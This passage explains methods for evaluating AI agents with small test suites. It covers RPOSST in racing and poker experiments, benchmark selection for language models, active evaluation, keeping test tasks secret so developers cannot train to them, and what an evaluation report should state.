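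The guarantee extends to new agents only if they are mixtures of the tuning agents. In the example, an agent that behaves like X in half its attempts and like Z in the other half has an error of 0.015, midway between the errors for X and Z. But a new agent that scores 0.6 on tests 1 and 4 and 0 on tests 2 and 3 has a pool average of 0.3 and scores 0.6 on the short test. Morrill and colleagues therefore recommend a varied group of tuning agents, both skilled and unskilled, produced by the same kind of training as the agents the evaluator expects to test later.

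### Races and poker

Morrill and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of two-player game, where each opponent serves as one test. They repeatedly hid some agents' results, built a short test from the rest, and measured its error on the hidden agents. They used four target weightings, which gave hard opponents different amounts of extra weight.

The first was a toy game they invented, in which a fast car tries to pass a slower one and each player picks a single angle. RPOSST did well on the agents that were hardest to assess, but so did a simpler method that minimises the largest error with equal weights. In a larger version, the researchers built the short test from only 20 of 500 agents, and RPOSST was still almost always among the best methods.

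The poker data came from two annual competitions for computer players, one with 12 entrants and the other with 15. RPOSST's advantage was clearest in the 15-player competition, where it could gain from unequal weights. In the 12-player competition, it was one of several methods with similarly low errors.

The third game was Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. The pool contained 46 drivers, 43 of them saved at different points in one training run and 3 built into the game. Each pair of drivers raced 20 times. When the researchers asked for two opponents, RPOSST chose the same pair in 90 of 100 trials. One wins about half its races, so it separates drivers of middling ability. The other is weaker, and only the worst drivers regularly lose to it, while the best almost always beat it. Testing against these two identified the same top three drivers as testing against all 46, and cut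 the races needed to test a new driver from 920 to 40.

In a second version of the races, which penalised collisions, every method had larger errors and RPOSST had no clear advantage. Nearly all the drivers behind the main result came from one training run, so they closely resemble each other. The poker players were more varied, but there were few of them. The experiments are good evidence that a short test can replace a large pool for agents of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for agents of a new design.

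### Comparing agents and exposing failures

A short suite that compares agents accurately can still miss serious failures. Suppose an agent fails completely on one test in a pool of 100 and the other agents pass it. That failure lowers the agent's pool score by one point, so a short suite that omits this test can be accurate to within about a point. But if the failure is dangerous, it may be the most important result in the matrix.

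RPOSST also reproduces the pool's faults. If half the mazes in the pool are sealed and the other half are copies of maze C, a suite of one sealed maze and one copy of C, weighted equally, reproduces every agent's score exactly. The sealed maze is useful because it lowers each agent's score to match its score on the full pool. An evaluator who doesn't want impossible or faulty tests has to remove them from the pool first.

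Research on choosing benchmarks for language models shows the same difference in aims. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, looks for a few benchmarks that predict a model's scores on the rest. Many benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The method he recommends matches each benchmark with the selected benchmark whose scores correlate with it most strongly. It then adds up these correlations:

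coverage = the sum, over all benchmarks, of the correlation with the best match among those selected

Starting with no benchmarks, the evaluator repeatedly adds the one that raises this sum the most. Across eleven collections of scores, this method was never significantly worse at predicting missing scores than two methods that choose the most informative benchmarks, and it was often better. One of those two methods favours benchmarks that the selected ones predict badly, so it may choose a benchmark that resembles no other and is therefore little help in predicting the remaining scores.

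Such a benchmark could be the most useful for exposing failures, because it could reveal a weakness that no other test would. Smola measured how well each method predicted scores, so his results don't show which would find more failures. An evaluator who wants both to compare agents and to expose failures should build a separate set of tests for each purpose and report their scores separately.

### Choosing tests as results come in

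RPOSST needs a full matrix of results before it can choose any tests. Other methods decide after each result what to run next. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that pick a test and two agents at each step and then update a ranking. Each method's error is the distance between its ranking and the true one, averaged over 10,000 steps.

In their artificial data, 8 agents take 50 tests, and each test has its own ranking of the agents, which differs more or less from the true ranking. They also simulated results from recorded scores of 8 players on 57 Atari games. These are the average errors in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect:

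| Method | Tests mostly agree | Tests often disagree | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random tests | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, a rating based on wins and losses | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

*Proportional representation* mostly uses a small group of tests whose rankings represent those of the full set, and it did best on the artificial data when the tests often disagreed. *Nash averaging* treats evaluation as a game in which one side picks agents to raise the score and the other picks tests to lower it. The Atari figure is for a slightly different version of this method. Nash averaging did badly because the side picking tests favours those on which agents score low, and the ranking on those tests can differ greatly from the true one. An evaluator who ranks agents on an adversarial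 suite runs the same risk.

Averaging scores did best in one column and worst in another. This may be partly because Lanctot and colleagues defined the true ranking for Atari as the one that disagrees least with the rankings in the individual games. That definition ignores the size of score differences, while averaging depends on it. The comparison also shows little about how much an evaluator can gain by choosing tests well, because most of the methods chose tests at random.

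### Keeping the tests private

A fixed suite becomes less useful once developers know what is in it. If they knew a racing suite contained only two opponents, they could train a driver to beat those two. That driver might not resemble any mixture of the tuning agents, in which case RPOSST's guarantee would no longer apply.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer trains for whatever the score rewards. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, there are always cases in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society.

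Their alternative is to draw a task at random and keep it secret until the developer has submitted a model. The developer then has a reason to train for every task that might come up, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. If B is the widest range of scores on any task, the loss to society is at most:

4B × the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance

The distance runs from 0, when the developer expects tasks in proportion to their importance, to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25. The incentive also disappears if the developer knows exactly which tasks the evaluator has.

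A score from a single task is very noisy, but using more tasks teaches the developer more about which ones the evaluator tends to use. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs and learns from the tasks used in each round, the loss after s of the F tasks have been used is at most 4B × s/(s + F). With 10,000 tasks and 100 used in each round, this bound rises from 0.04B after one round to 0.36B after ten.

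Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can limit this loss by adding tasks that fill gaps, which incident reports and audits can reveal. In their simulation, which used 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, the evaluator at first knew of only four of the eight relevant skills. Without new tasks, the loss grew each round, and it grew faster when each round used more tasks. When the evaluator regularly added tasks, the loss rose at first and then fell. The experiment also simulated the developer, so the results don't show how real companies would respond.

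Keeping tests private prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers or broken checkers. To allow such checks, an evaluator can give independent auditors access under confidentiality, or publish tests after retiring them from the suite.

### What to report

A score on an adversarial suite is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator built the suite. The table lists what a report should state, with entries for an invented suite of 100 mazes meant to find failures before deployment:

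| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the evaluator chose the tests | 10,000 random mazes, ten runs each; the 100 with the highest possible regret for this agent, with at most 10 from any one type of maze |
| The comparison class | Agents that see only the adjacent squares and have 200 steps; mazes that look identical to the agent count as one test |
| Both bounds on regret | Average guaranteed regret 0.22, measured against three reference agents; average possible regret 0.74, with an upper bound of 1.0 on every maze |
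| Evidence of feasibility | A search found a route of at most 200 steps in all 100 mazes; a reference agent with the same view has solved 83 |
| The audit | Two people reviewed the recordings for all 100 mazes and for a random sample of mazes the agent passed; they replaced 3 mazes with faulty checkers |
| Scores before and after selection | 0.11 in the selection runs; 0.26 in 100 fresh runs per maze |

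The last row shows that chance accounted for part of the low score in the selection runs. The gap between 0.22 and 0.74 shows how much is still unknown about what a better agent could achieve. The 17 mazes that no reference agent has solved are the first place to look for serious weaknesses or for mazes that no agent with this view could solve.

The evaluator should also report the regrets from the fresh runs, and give results for individual mazes as well as averages. Even if the suite is private, the report can include everything in the table without revealing the mazes. The report should also list the agents whose failures the evaluator used to choose the tests.
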